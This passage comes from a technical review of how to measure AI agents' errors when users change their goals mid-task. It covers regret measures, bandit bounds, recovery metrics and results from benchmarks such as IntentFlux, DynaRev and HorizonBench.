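On real websites, restarting can also lose an agent's progress, such as the page it has reached and the filters it has set. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues tested several ways for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to handle a revision, all with the same limit of 100 steps. An agent that carried on without a restart met 64.7% of requirements on average. When software combined all the instructions so far into one updated request and left the browser as it was, the average rose to 71.8%, and the agent used fewer steps. The average was 58.6% with a browser reset alone and 52.5% with both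 a reset and the combined request.

Clearing the agent's interaction history barely changed the average, at 64.8%. The agent evidently didn't need most of its history, but it did need a clear statement of the current goal and the progress saved in the browser. This applies when the old progress is still useful. If the user switches from booking a flight to booking a train, starting over may be faster than working back from the flight search.

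### Why a fast response may come too late

Suppose an agent books a $300 hotel room with a $60 cancellation fee, and the user then decides to stay with a friend. The user pays $60 whether the agent cancels within one turn or takes five. An agent that had known the final plan from the start would have avoided the fee by not booking the room. The fee depends on when the user changed plans and what the agent had already done, so faster recovery would not reduce it.

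Now suppose the booking becomes nonrefundable at midnight, and the slower agent misses the deadline. The user loses $300. Of that, $60 was unavoidable once the user had changed plans, and slow recovery accounts for the other $240. More generally, if $C_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the cost when the agent knows the final goal from the start, $C_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the lowest cost still achievable when the goal changes, and $C_{\mathrm{agent}}$ is what the agent's run actually costs, then

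$$C_{\mathrm{agent}} - C_{\mathrm{clean}} = \underbrace{(C_{\mathrm{best}} - C_{\mathrm{clean}})}_{\text{unavoidable after the change}} + \underbrace{(C_{\mathrm{agent}} - C_{\mathrm{best}})}_{\text{due to poor recovery}}.$$

StreamBench compares agents with the clean condition, so it measures the two parts together. To separate them, a tester would also need to work out the best outcome still possible when the goal changes, perhaps by writing an ideal recovery for each task. Zhai and colleagues come closest to this when they vary how late the instruction arrives. Once the agent had taken every action with a lasting effect, all the strategies scored similarly, between 2.89 and 3.11. But these runs used a scripted stand-in for the language model, so they show how the strategies behave under the benchmark's rules more than how a real agent would behave.

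The unavoidable part may still be the agent's fault if it acted too soon. An agent that compares hotels and asks for confirmation before paying leaves less to undo if the user changes their mind. Recovery time doesn't account for this caution because it is measured only from when the goal changes. Testers could record which hard-to-undo actions each agent has taken by that point, and use control runs with no goal change to check how much its caution slows down users who never change their minds.

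## Counting the errors made during the transition

Recovery time does not measure how much goes wrong while an agent is recovering. Researchers in online learning, the study of programs that learn while making a series of decisions, measure such losses using regret, which is the agent's total loss minus that of a reference. When goals change, regret depends heavily on the reference used.

### Static and dynamic regret

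Let $\ell_t(a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ in round $t$, and let $a_t$ be the agent's action. Static regret compares the agent with the best single action for the whole run, and dynamic regret compares it with the best action in each round:

$$R_{\text{static}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a), \qquad R_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \ell_t(a)\Big).$$

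Suppose a user wants A for 60 rounds and then B for 40, and each wrong choice counts as a loss of 1. An agent that always gives A makes 40 errors. Always giving A is also the best fixed choice, so the agent's static regret is zero. An agent that always knew the current goal would make no errors, so the first agent's dynamic regret is 40. An agent that switched to B after one error would have a dynamic regret of 1 and a static regret of −39.

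An agent that never notices a change can thus still score well on static regret. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) points out that the gap between the two references can grow in proportion to the length of the run. If the user wanted A for 600 rounds and B for 400, the gap would be 400.

Dynamic regret is never lower than static regret, as *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (2019) notes, but a high value doesn't always indicate a poor agent. If the user chose between A and B by tossing a coin before each of 200 rounds, any agent that couldn't see the coin would make about 100 errors.

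Unlike transition error, dynamic regret includes errors made before the change and after recovery. But a tester can calculate it without deciding when the change began or what level of performance counts as recovery, which makes it useful when a goal changes gradually.

### How hard a run is

A regret of 40 may be poor if the goal changed once but excellent if it changed a hundred times. Theorists therefore state the lowest regret an agent can guarantee as a function of how much the goal changes, measured by the number of changes or their total size.

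Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, counted changes. An "expert" in their work is any source of predictions, such as a rule about what the user wants. After each round, the program sees how well every expert did and adjusts the weight it gives to each. If the best expert changes $K$ times among $n$ experts in $T$ rounds, the program's extra loss, for suitable measures of loss, is at most on the order of

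$$K\log n + K\log(T/K).$$

Roughly, the $K \log n$ term counts the extra errors made while finding the new best expert after each change, and the $K\log(T/K)$ term counts those made because the times of the changes aren't known in advance. The fixed-share method regularly returns a little weight to every expert, so one that has been wrong for a long time can quickly regain influence.

For goals that vary continuously, such as how much a traveller will pay to save an hour, Zinkevich (2003) used path length, the total distance the goal moves: $P = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert$, where $u_t$ is the ideal setting in round $t$. A goal that moves from 0.2 to 0.8 has a path length of 0.6 whether it moves in one jump or in sixty small steps. If it then returns to 0.2, the path length is 1.2.

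Zinkevich analysed a method that moves its setting a short way in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara give the bound as

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{PD}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the largest distance between two settings, and $G$ limits how steeply the loss can rise. Small steps make $PD/\eta$ large, because the method follows the goal too slowly. Large steps make $T\eta G^2/2$ large, because it overreacts to each loss. With $D = G = 1$ and 100 rounds, the best step size is 0.1 if the goal never moves and 0.3 if it crosses the whole range four times. The corresponding bounds are 10 and 30.

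### When the agent sees only the result of its own choice

An agent that brings coffee doesn't find out how much the user would have liked tea. Theorists call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who faces several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one they play.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied payouts that change abruptly at unknown times. One of their methods estimates each option's value from only the last $\tau$ rounds. A short window makes the agent retest every option repeatedly, while a long one can keep it on a wrong option for up to about $\tau$ rounds after each change. With the window that best balances these errors, regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ changes is at most on the order of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. For 10,000 rounds with payouts between 0 and 1, their formula gives a window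 of about 430 rounds if there are two changes and 215 if there are eight.

Besbes and colleagues added up the sizes of the changes. If $\mu_t^a$ is the average payout of option $a$ in round $t$, the total variation is

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\left|\mu_t^a - \mu_{t+1}^a\right|.$$

Suppose a user's liking for coffee falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in seventy steps of 0.01. The liking changes 70 times, but the total variation $V$ is only 0.7. Besbes and colleagues prove that, with $n$ options and $T$ rounds, every method has worst-case regret of at least the order of $(nV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and that some method comes close to this bound.

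Because these formulas leave out constant factors, their values for a single run are not comparable. Their growth is easier to compare, so the table shows what happens to them if a deployment becomes four times as long but the goal changes no more than before.

| What the agent sees | Measure of change | Regret grows like | Effect of four times the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of every option | Number of changes | $K\log n + K\log(T/K)$ | Adds a fixed amount per change |
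| How the loss varies around its choice | Path length | $\sqrt{T}\,(1+P)$ | Doubles |
| Only the result of its choice | Number of changes | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | Slightly more than doubles |
| Only the result of its choice | Total variation | $(nV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Rises about 2.5 times |

Regret depends on the user's feedback as well as on the agent. Two benchmarks with the same goal changes can produce very different total regret for the same agent if one benchmark's simulated user explains each error and the other's only expresses displeasure.

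### Fewer errors now, more errors later

Garivier and Moulines also prove that an agent can't minimize errors both when the goal stays the same and when it changes. If a method has regret $R$ in a game where nothing changes, its regret is at least on the order of $T/R$ in a matching game where a neglected option becomes the best for a while. Standard methods for unchanging games have regret of only about $\log T$, so a change can raise their regret to about $T/\log T$. For 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 1,100, compared with 100 for the best compromise, again ignoring constants.

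Their simulation shows how this happens. Option 1 paid out half the time throughout, while option 3 paid out 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid out 90%. A standard method that never discards old results found option 3 quickly when it improved, because the method had rarely tried that option and its estimate of the option's value was still uncertain. But when option 3 got worse again, the method took a very long time to return to option 1, because it had accumulated a great deal of outdated evidence in favour of option 3.

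*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a similar trade-off exists even when payouts have no randomness. It arises because an option can improve while the agent isn't trying it. An assistant that always orders from a user's favourite restaurant may make no errors for months, but it can't find out that the user would now prefer the place next door.

### A bound for agents that keep notes

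In deployment, users often say what the agent should have done. Liang and colleagues' theory for PAHF assumes this kind of feedback, so its bounds are much lower than those for bandits. For unambiguous requests, the theory gives errors in proportion to $T$ without corrections and at most $K$ errors with them, as described in the first section.

To prove the result for an agent that ignores corrections, Liang and colleagues suppose that a user switches once from an old option to a new one, and is equally likely to do so in any round. The requests look the same before and after the switch, so the agent's choices cannot depend on when it happens. In round $t$, the old option is wrong with probability $t/T$ and the new one with probability $1 - t/T$. The best plan is to change options halfway through. The chance of an error then rises from near zero to one half and falls back, averaging about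 one quarter. Any such agent therefore makes at least about $T/4$ errors on average, or 50 in 200 rounds.

Their second proposition covers requests that are ambiguous even though the goal is stable. Let $\gamma$ be the share of such rounds. An agent that never asks for clarification makes errors in proportion to $\gamma T$. If it can ask questions with $m$ possible answers, and each answer cuts the probability of a wrong choice by at least a factor of $m$, then $k$ questions reduce expected errors on those rounds to at most $\gamma T m^{-k}$.

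The theorem combines the two results. An agent that asks up to $k$ questions about each ambiguous request and updates its notes at the first error after each change has an expected dynamic regret of

$$O\big(K + \gamma T m^{-k}\big).$$

The ideal agent makes no errors here, so dynamic regret is the number of errors. Consider 200 rounds with four changes, where 10% of requests are ambiguous and each question has three possible answers. With two questions, the number of errors is 4 + 20/9, or about 6, up to a constant factor. The following table varies the number of questions.

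| Questions per ambiguous request | Total questions | Errors from changes | Errors from ambiguity | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

Going from two questions to three adds 20 questions in total and prevents only about 1.5 errors. Regret doesn't include the user's effort in answering, so more questions always look better by this measure. In the experiments, Liang and colleagues allowed only one question per task to limit the burden on users.

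### When the assumptions fail

The proof for agents that ignore corrections concerns an average over possible switch times, and such an agent can make far fewer errors in particular runs. An agent that keeps giving the old option makes 100 errors if the user switches in round 101 of 200, but only one if the user switches in the last round. Even an agent that never adapts will therefore have low regret on a benchmark where the user switches late.

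The proof also assumes that an agent asks questions only when a request seems ambiguous. Suppose instead that it checks before every tenth task whether the user still wants the same thing. It would then make an average of 4.5 errors after each change. With four changes in 200 rounds, that comes to 18 errors and 20 questions, even if the agent never uses a correction. Corrections are therefore necessary only for agents that don't check whether their notes are still accurate.

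The bound of one error per change holds only if each correction reveals the right action. If the user says only that the choice was wrong, the agent has to try the remaining options. With four equally plausible options, it makes two errors per change on average, and with ten it makes five. Four changes would then cause an average of 8 or 20 errors instead of 4.

The bound also assumes that one correction repairs everything the change affected. This doesn't fit Liang and colleagues' own shopping experiment, where each user has preferences about three features in each of ten product categories. The persona swap can alter any of these 30 sets of preferences, and after a wrong purchase the simulated user identifies only the feature at fault. An agent may therefore need dozens of corrections to learn the new persona after a single swap. To apply the bound here, a tester would have to count each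 separately learned preference as its own change.

Users can also give mistaken feedback. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't explicitly handle this. Suppose a user wrongly complains about 2% of correct actions. Each time, the agent overwrites a correct note, gets a later request wrong and needs another correction. Over 200 rounds, this would add about four errors, as many as the four real changes cause.

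### Substitutes used in experiments

Experimenters often report simpler totals than regret. One is the running error rate that Liang and colleagues report for PAHF, under the name average cumulative personalization error:

$$\mathrm{ACPE}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathrm{PE}_s,$$

where $\mathrm{PE}_s$ is the share of tasks the agent got wrong on pass $s$. If every task has a right answer, multiplying this average by the number of tasks attempted gives the dynamic regret for the phase. For instance, an average of 50% over three passes of 30 tasks means 45 errors. If the agent then fails 30% of tasks on every later pass, the average falls to 36% by the tenth, although the agent has stopped improving. Results are therefore comparable only after the same number of passes.

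The average can also show small differences that are hard to see in a learning curve. After the persona swap, Liang and colleagues' agent with both kinds of feedback had nearly the same success curve as their agent with corrections alone, but a lower cumulative error.

Two other measures come from reinforcement learning, where performance is usually a score instead of a count of errors. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, a paper first released in January, tested a method that makes a program act more randomly when its predictions start to fail. They changed the targets, physics or other conditions of 12 simulated tasks, most of them involving robots, and calculated the area under each program's performance curve (AUC). Their normalized area divides this by the area for a standard program, Soft Actor-Critic, on unchanged tasks of the same family. Their drop-area ratio compares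 each program with itself:

$$\text{DropRatio} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{change}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{no change}}}.$$

A ratio of 0.25 means that the program lost a quarter of its total score because of the changes. The denominator comes from a no-change control, which removes weaknesses the program would have had anyway. But it also means the ratio can get worse when the program gets better. These are the results for PPO, another standard program, on five simulated movement tasks with abrupt changes:

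| | PPO | PPO with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized area, no change | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Normalized area, abrupt changes | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Drop-area ratio | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Average recovery time, share of training | 10.1% | 6.8% |

With the new method, PPO performed better under changes and recovered faster on all five tasks. Its drop-area ratio still rose because its performance without changes improved even more. Anyone using this ratio to choose between the two programs would pick the one that did worse both with and without changes.

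The ratio can also be negative. On the simplest task, PPO with the new method had a normalized area of 0.92 with abrupt changes and 0.89 without them, which gives a ratio of −0.03. A program can score higher after a change if the new conditions are easier, so a ratio near zero doesn't prove that it adapted well.

### What a total hides

In the first section's example of 20 tasks, Agent A failed the six right after the goal changed, and Agent B's six failures were scattered. Suppose that without a change A would have completed all 20 tasks and B would still have completed 14. The measures then give the following results:

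| Measure | Compared with | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | An ideal agent | 6 | 6 |
| Average cumulative error | Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Normalized area | A standard agent that completes all 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drop-area ratio | The same agent with no change | 0.30 | 0 |

Only the drop-area ratio distinguishes A from B, because it's the only measure that accounts for B's ordinary failures. But it doesn't depend on when A's failures occurred. If A's six failures had been spread over the ten tasks after the change, its ratio would still be 0.30, even though it might not have recovered by the end.

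A plot of cumulative regret preserves this information. Agent A's line is flat for ten tasks, climbs to 6 by task 16 and is flat again afterwards, which shows that the agent has recovered. Agent B's line climbs at about the same rate throughout. The slope at any point is the agent's current error rate, so the plot shows both the transition error and the error rate after recovery.

A plot of average regret is harder to read. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in its first 50 rounds and then one error every five rounds. Its average regret falls from 0.40 at round 50 to 0.30 at round 100, so it seems to still be improving, although its error rate hasn't changed since round 50.

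### Lag behind a gradual change

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, May 2026) tested a system that summarizes product reviews for individual users. The system represents each user's interests as weights on ten themes, picks review sentences that fit those weights, and updates the weights when the user rates the summary. A language model, Gemma-3-4B or FLAN-T5, only rewrites the chosen sentences. In the drift test, the simulated user's interest moved steadily from one theme to another over a fixed period.

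Both versions of the system lagged behind the user, since feedback arrived only after each summary. The version that chose sentences partly at random gradually shifted its weights to the new theme. The version that always chose the best match for its current estimate recovered less well, probably because it showed the user few sentences about the new theme and learned little from the ratings. This resembles the trade-off in bandit problems, where an agent that never tries alternatives may not discover a change.

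Roy and colleagues measure drift by path length, so the same shift counts equally whether it takes one round or fifty. For an agent that follows the user with a fixed delay, the total loss is also the same in both cases. Suppose an agent serves one dinner a week and is always five weeks behind a user who goes from wanting no vegetarian dinners to wanting only vegetarian dinners. After a sudden change, the agent gets five dinners in a row wrong. If the change takes 50 weeks, the share of vegetarian dinners it serves is at most ten percentage points too low in any week, but these gaps also add up to five dinners. The user would probably notice the sudden failure much sooner, and a correction could then shorten the delay.

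The average regret in PREFER rose around the transition and then declined. Roy and colleagues calculate regret from a substitute loss based on the user's ratings, because the system never observes the user's true interests. Those interests don't necessarily minimize the substitute loss, so regret can be negative, and a low value doesn't establish that the system has estimated them accurately. They also compare the estimated weights directly with the true ones, which is better evidence of the system's lag after the transition. Their theoretical upper limit on regret was far above the regret they observed, so it is a poor guide to actual performance.

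### Weighting errors by harm

An error count gives a wrong drink and a wrong hotel booking the same weight. Dynamic regret can weight them differently, because its loss $\ell_t$ can be an amount of money, time or harm.

In Garivier and Moulines' simulation, an agent that chose option 1 for 100 rounds while option 3 was at its best would lose 40 payouts on average. An agent that stayed with option 3 for 100 rounds after it got worse again would lose only 10. Garivier and Moulines plot how often each method chose option 1 separately from the payout that method lost, because a wrong option can still yield a fairly high payout.

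The choice of weights can reverse a comparison between agents. If one agent brings 20 drinks that the user no longer wants, at $3 each, it wastes $60. Another that makes one $240 booking it can't cancel commits one-twentieth as many errors but costs the user four times as much. Rare, expensive errors can also dominate a weighted total, so a comparison based on a few dozen goal changes may depend on one or two bookings. Reporting the count alongside the weighted total lets readers see when this happens.

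Unlike a comparison with the clean condition, dynamic regret also excludes losses that the agent could have avoided only by knowing about the goal change in advance. In the hotel example from the previous section, the user lost $300, of which $60 was an unavoidable cancellation fee. Dynamic regret compares the slow agent with an ideal agent that knows only the current goal, which would also have booked the room but then cancelled it promptly and paid the fee. The slow agent's dynamic regret is therefore $240, while its shortfall against the clean condition is $300.

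### Knowing the goal at every step

To calculate dynamic regret, a tester must know the right action in every round. This is possible in simulations because their designers write the user's preferences. In PREFER's main tests, for example, the evaluator has the user's exact weights and hides them from the system. Roy and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-5-mini played five users described in ordinary language. These descriptions don't give exact weights, so the researchers compared the system's ratings with those of a version that didn't learn. Learning raised the average rating by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.049. This comparison shows that learning helped, but it doesn't measure how far the system was from ideal.

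Corrections from real users are an imperfect substitute for this knowledge. If users correct only half of an agent's errors, a count of corrections gives half the true total. The count also favours agents whose errors are harder to notice.

A tester who knows both the old and new goals may still misjudge when the user switched. Suppose a user switches from wanting A to wanting B after task 100, but the tester records the switch as happening after task 105. An agent that adapts at once gives B on the next five tasks and is marked wrong on all five, while an agent that keeps giving A on those tasks is marked right. When the timing is uncertain, the tester can calculate regret for the earliest and latest plausible switch points and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

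## Separating errors caused by the old goal from other errors

Suppose a user spends twenty messages planning a trip to Lyon, switches to Marseille, lowers the hotel budget from €200 to €120 a night, and then gets a room that costs too much. The agent may have applied the old budget. But it may also have lost track of a long conversation, missed its own note about the new budget, or been unable to find a cheap room in Marseille at all. Only the first of these is a stale error. Each explanation needs its own control:

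| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The conversation is long | A no-change control with the same number of turns |
| The new task is hard | The clean condition |
| The agent did not retrieve the update | A run with the relevant messages already in its context |
| The agent misunderstood the new goal | A run in which the tester states the correct current goal |
| The old goal still influences the agent | A run with an irrelevant message in place of the old goal |

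The error itself is also a clue. A room at €190 fits the old budget, whereas one at €400 fits neither.

### Replacing one sentence

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) applied the last of these controls to 74 questions about facts that change. In one version, the model saw the latest statement of a fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an outdated statement of the same fact replaced one of the unrelated ones. There, the model might read that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and later that Thomas Kyd did, and be told to trust the later statement.

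Without the outdated statement, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65, and in all 50 errors they gave the outdated answer. Both versions had four statements and included the update, so neither length nor retrieval explains the errors. However, Beaumarchais really did write the play, so the models may have relied on what they learned in training. Invented preferences would avoid this problem, since a fictional user's favorite drink wouldn't be in the training data.

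In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the value of a variable and asked for the current one. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 gave an earlier value of the same variable, while the model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without updates. Newer models often failed on more complex histories. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state from logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18, though nine of Opus's 22 failures were answers that hit the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when they received the current state directly.

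Guo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the internal activity of two smaller models. Even when the models answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability above 80%. The update was still available inside the models, but they failed to use it. Agents with limited memory can fail at an earlier stage. *Supersede* (2026) found that these agents could read updates but did not maintain them as the conversation grew.

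Errors caused by an old goal may become harder to recognize as changes accumulate. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models at first confused the current value with the one just before it, then with much older values, and eventually gave values that were not in the context.

### Old goals that affect the grade

IntentFlux (Zhang et al., September 2026) tests for stale goals in programming, math, database queries, tool calls and writing. A simulated user builds each task over many messages by adding, deleting and replacing goals. After the last edit, the goal matches an existing benchmark task, so the original grader can score the answer.

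An old goal is either a replaced value, as when a user asks for a program in Java and then switches to Python, or a withdrawn constraint, as when a user asks the program to skip negative numbers and then drops that requirement. Zhang and colleagues used a withdrawn constraint only if still obeying it would change the grade. InterruptBench's retraction tasks had no effective check of this kind.

Each task also has a clean condition. If $c_i$ is 1 when the agent gets full credit on task $i$ and 0 otherwise, the cost of the changing dialogue is

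$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(c_i^{\text{clean}} - c_i^{\text{changing}}\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy level allows one replaced value and one withdrawn constraint per goal, and the hard level allows up to five of each.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Hard | Gap, clean to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
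| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 | 0.344 |

These gaps understate the damage because 42 of the 125 tasks are summaries and table descriptions, which receive full credit only for a perfect score. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got a perfect score on these, even in the clean condition. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks in the clean condition but only 33 at the hard level.

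### Length and the order of information

The hard dialogues are also longer. In a larger set of 627 tasks, they averaged 37 turns, compared with 13 at the easy level. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a no-change control with Qwen3.5-122B. The user stated the final goal in the first message and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed, for as many turns as in the changing dialogue. These are the mean scores, which include partial credit:

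| Tasks | Single message | Long, no changes | Long, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Database queries | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Tool calls | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| Math | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| All 125, including writing | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

Of the total loss of 0.309, the extra turns account for 0.044 and the changing goal for the remaining 0.265. But in math, the agent did just as badly when the goal stayed the same, apparently because it committed to an answer too early. Without this control, a tester would have blamed goal changes for six failures on the 21 math problems.

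The 0.265 may still include errors that the old goal didn't cause. The control gives the agent the whole goal at once, while the changing dialogue spreads it over many messages. The agent could have trouble putting those pieces together even if the user never revised any of them.

### Telling the agent the correct goal

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the correct final goal at the end of the changing dialogue. Its mean score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, compared with 0.778 in the clean condition. Stating the goal therefore recovered 44% of the loss. The rest remained, possibly because the agent's context still contained plans and conclusions based on the old goal.

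(The 0.367 comes from different runs than the 0.469 in the length test. The same model's scores with changing goals range from 0.232 to 0.469 across the paper, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.)

Zhang and colleagues also built StateForge, which uses a language model to keep an up-to-date list of the user's goals. It raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two systems that compress the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old goal and the new one. However, in a rerun with equal compute, a plain recap did about as well as StateForge (0.441 and 0.428), so the evidence doesn't show that such a list works better than a recap.

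### Exceptions in the IntentFlux results

More goal changes did not always lower scores. As the difficulty rose from easy to hard in the larger set, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 0.582 to 0.273 on LiveCodeBench but rose from 0.657 to 0.705 on tool calls. Changing the goal still hurt performance on tool calls, where the score at the hard level was 0.333 lower than in the clean condition.

A common error in the tool calls was putting the new value in the wrong field. If the user changes a departure city to Boston and the agent enters Boston as the destination, the agent has noticed the change but misapplied it. Agents also often correctly left out a goal that the user had deleted but still failed the task. The gap between clean and changing dialogues therefore doesn't measure the rate of errors caused by the old goal, and Zhang and colleagues don't report that rate.

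The interactive test has 100 tasks in simulated services such as food delivery and travel booking. When goals changed, Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, but it fully completed 19% of tasks in both conditions, so a pass-or-fail measure would have missed the drop. In another version, the simulated user restated the complete goal before finishing, and the score rose to 0.720. A user simulator that sums up its request can therefore hide the problem.

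Stating the correct goal in this test gave a score of 0.764 and a full completion rate of 31%. Both were higher than in the clean condition, as sometimes happened in DynaRev.

### Revealed details, revised details and switched tasks

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, provide the missing control for goals that arrive in pieces. Their simulated users do three things:

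- reveal a detail, such as adding that a restaurant in New York must be vegan;
- revise a detail, such as changing New York to Brooklyn;
- switch to a related task, such as booking a table after looking for restaurants.

Revealing a detail doesn't change what the user wants, so a loss from reveals alone cannot be a stale error. As in IntentFlux, each conversation ends with the goal of an existing benchmark task. In the main test, from July 2026, the user did each of these things twice over seven messages. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the single-message result first:

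| Model | Math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
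| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The zeros in software repair are misleading because several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by exploring files. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit it more readily. DeepSeek kept all of its single-message score, which may be partly due to the higher limit.

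Separate tests with GPT-5.5 show which part of the conversation caused the losses:

| What the user does (twice) | Math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises details | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |

Revised details, which most resemble the replaced values in IntentFlux, lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four points. Switching tasks lowered them much more in math and database queries. In search, the largest drop came from revealing details gradually while the goal stayed the same. A tester who compared only the single-message and seven-message results would have wrongly attributed much of that drop to stale goals.

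Unlike in IntentFlux, lengthening the dialogue did not by itself reduce accuracy in math. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of problems in four-message conversations with one reveal, one revision and one switch, and 87.5% when the user added three messages that changed nothing. It solved 82.0% when the three added messages instead contained further reveals, revisions and switches. The two benchmarks used different models and filler wording, so each needs its own length control.

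A failure after a switch is also harder to interpret than one after a revision. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it scored 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. When it failed after a switch, it might have continued with the old task, which would be a stale error, or it might have moved to the new task and lost details that still applied, which would be a different kind of error.

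### What helped, and what made it worse

Restating the full current goal with each message raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with switched tasks from 65% to 75%. Its single-message score was 80%, so restating the goal recovered two-thirds of the loss, a larger share than in IntentFlux. Fewer than 50 training steps on conversations with changing goals also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on such problems from 64% to 76%, without lowering its single-message accuracy.

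GPT-5.1 solved 83.0% of the changing math problems without reasoning and 82.0% with it, so reasoning did not help. It made a large difference in card sorting, where the model has to deduce an unknown rule. In the math problems, the user has stated every detail, and the difficulty is in using the right ones.

A change can also do more damage when the task is harder. When Tack and colleagues removed hints containing specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries fell by 3.6% of its original value in the single-message version and by 9.0% in changing conversations. Subtracting the clean score therefore does not entirely remove the effect of difficulty, so testers should compare agents on tasks of several difficulty levels.

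### When the user never states the new preference

In both of those benchmarks, the user announces each change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the user doesn't announce, in simulated conversations spanning six months. The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed.

In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories and imagery. After several life events, including a fire at the restaurant, the owner comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The conversations about these events do not state the new preference, though later conversations may. When the owner asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, the model chooses among five replies. One is a three-step plan, one is a story in the old style, and three fit other styles.

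If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of the errors would match the old preference. Li and colleagues found that an average of 29.2% did across 25 models. The share was above 25% for every model, and significantly so for 23 of them. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

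The old preference explains only a small part of the low scores. The average model correctly answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of questions about preferences that had never changed. The errors imply a similarly small effect. Models got about 75% of the questions about changed preferences wrong, and they chose the old preference in 29.2% of those errors, compared with an expected 25%. The excess is about 3 in every 100 answers.

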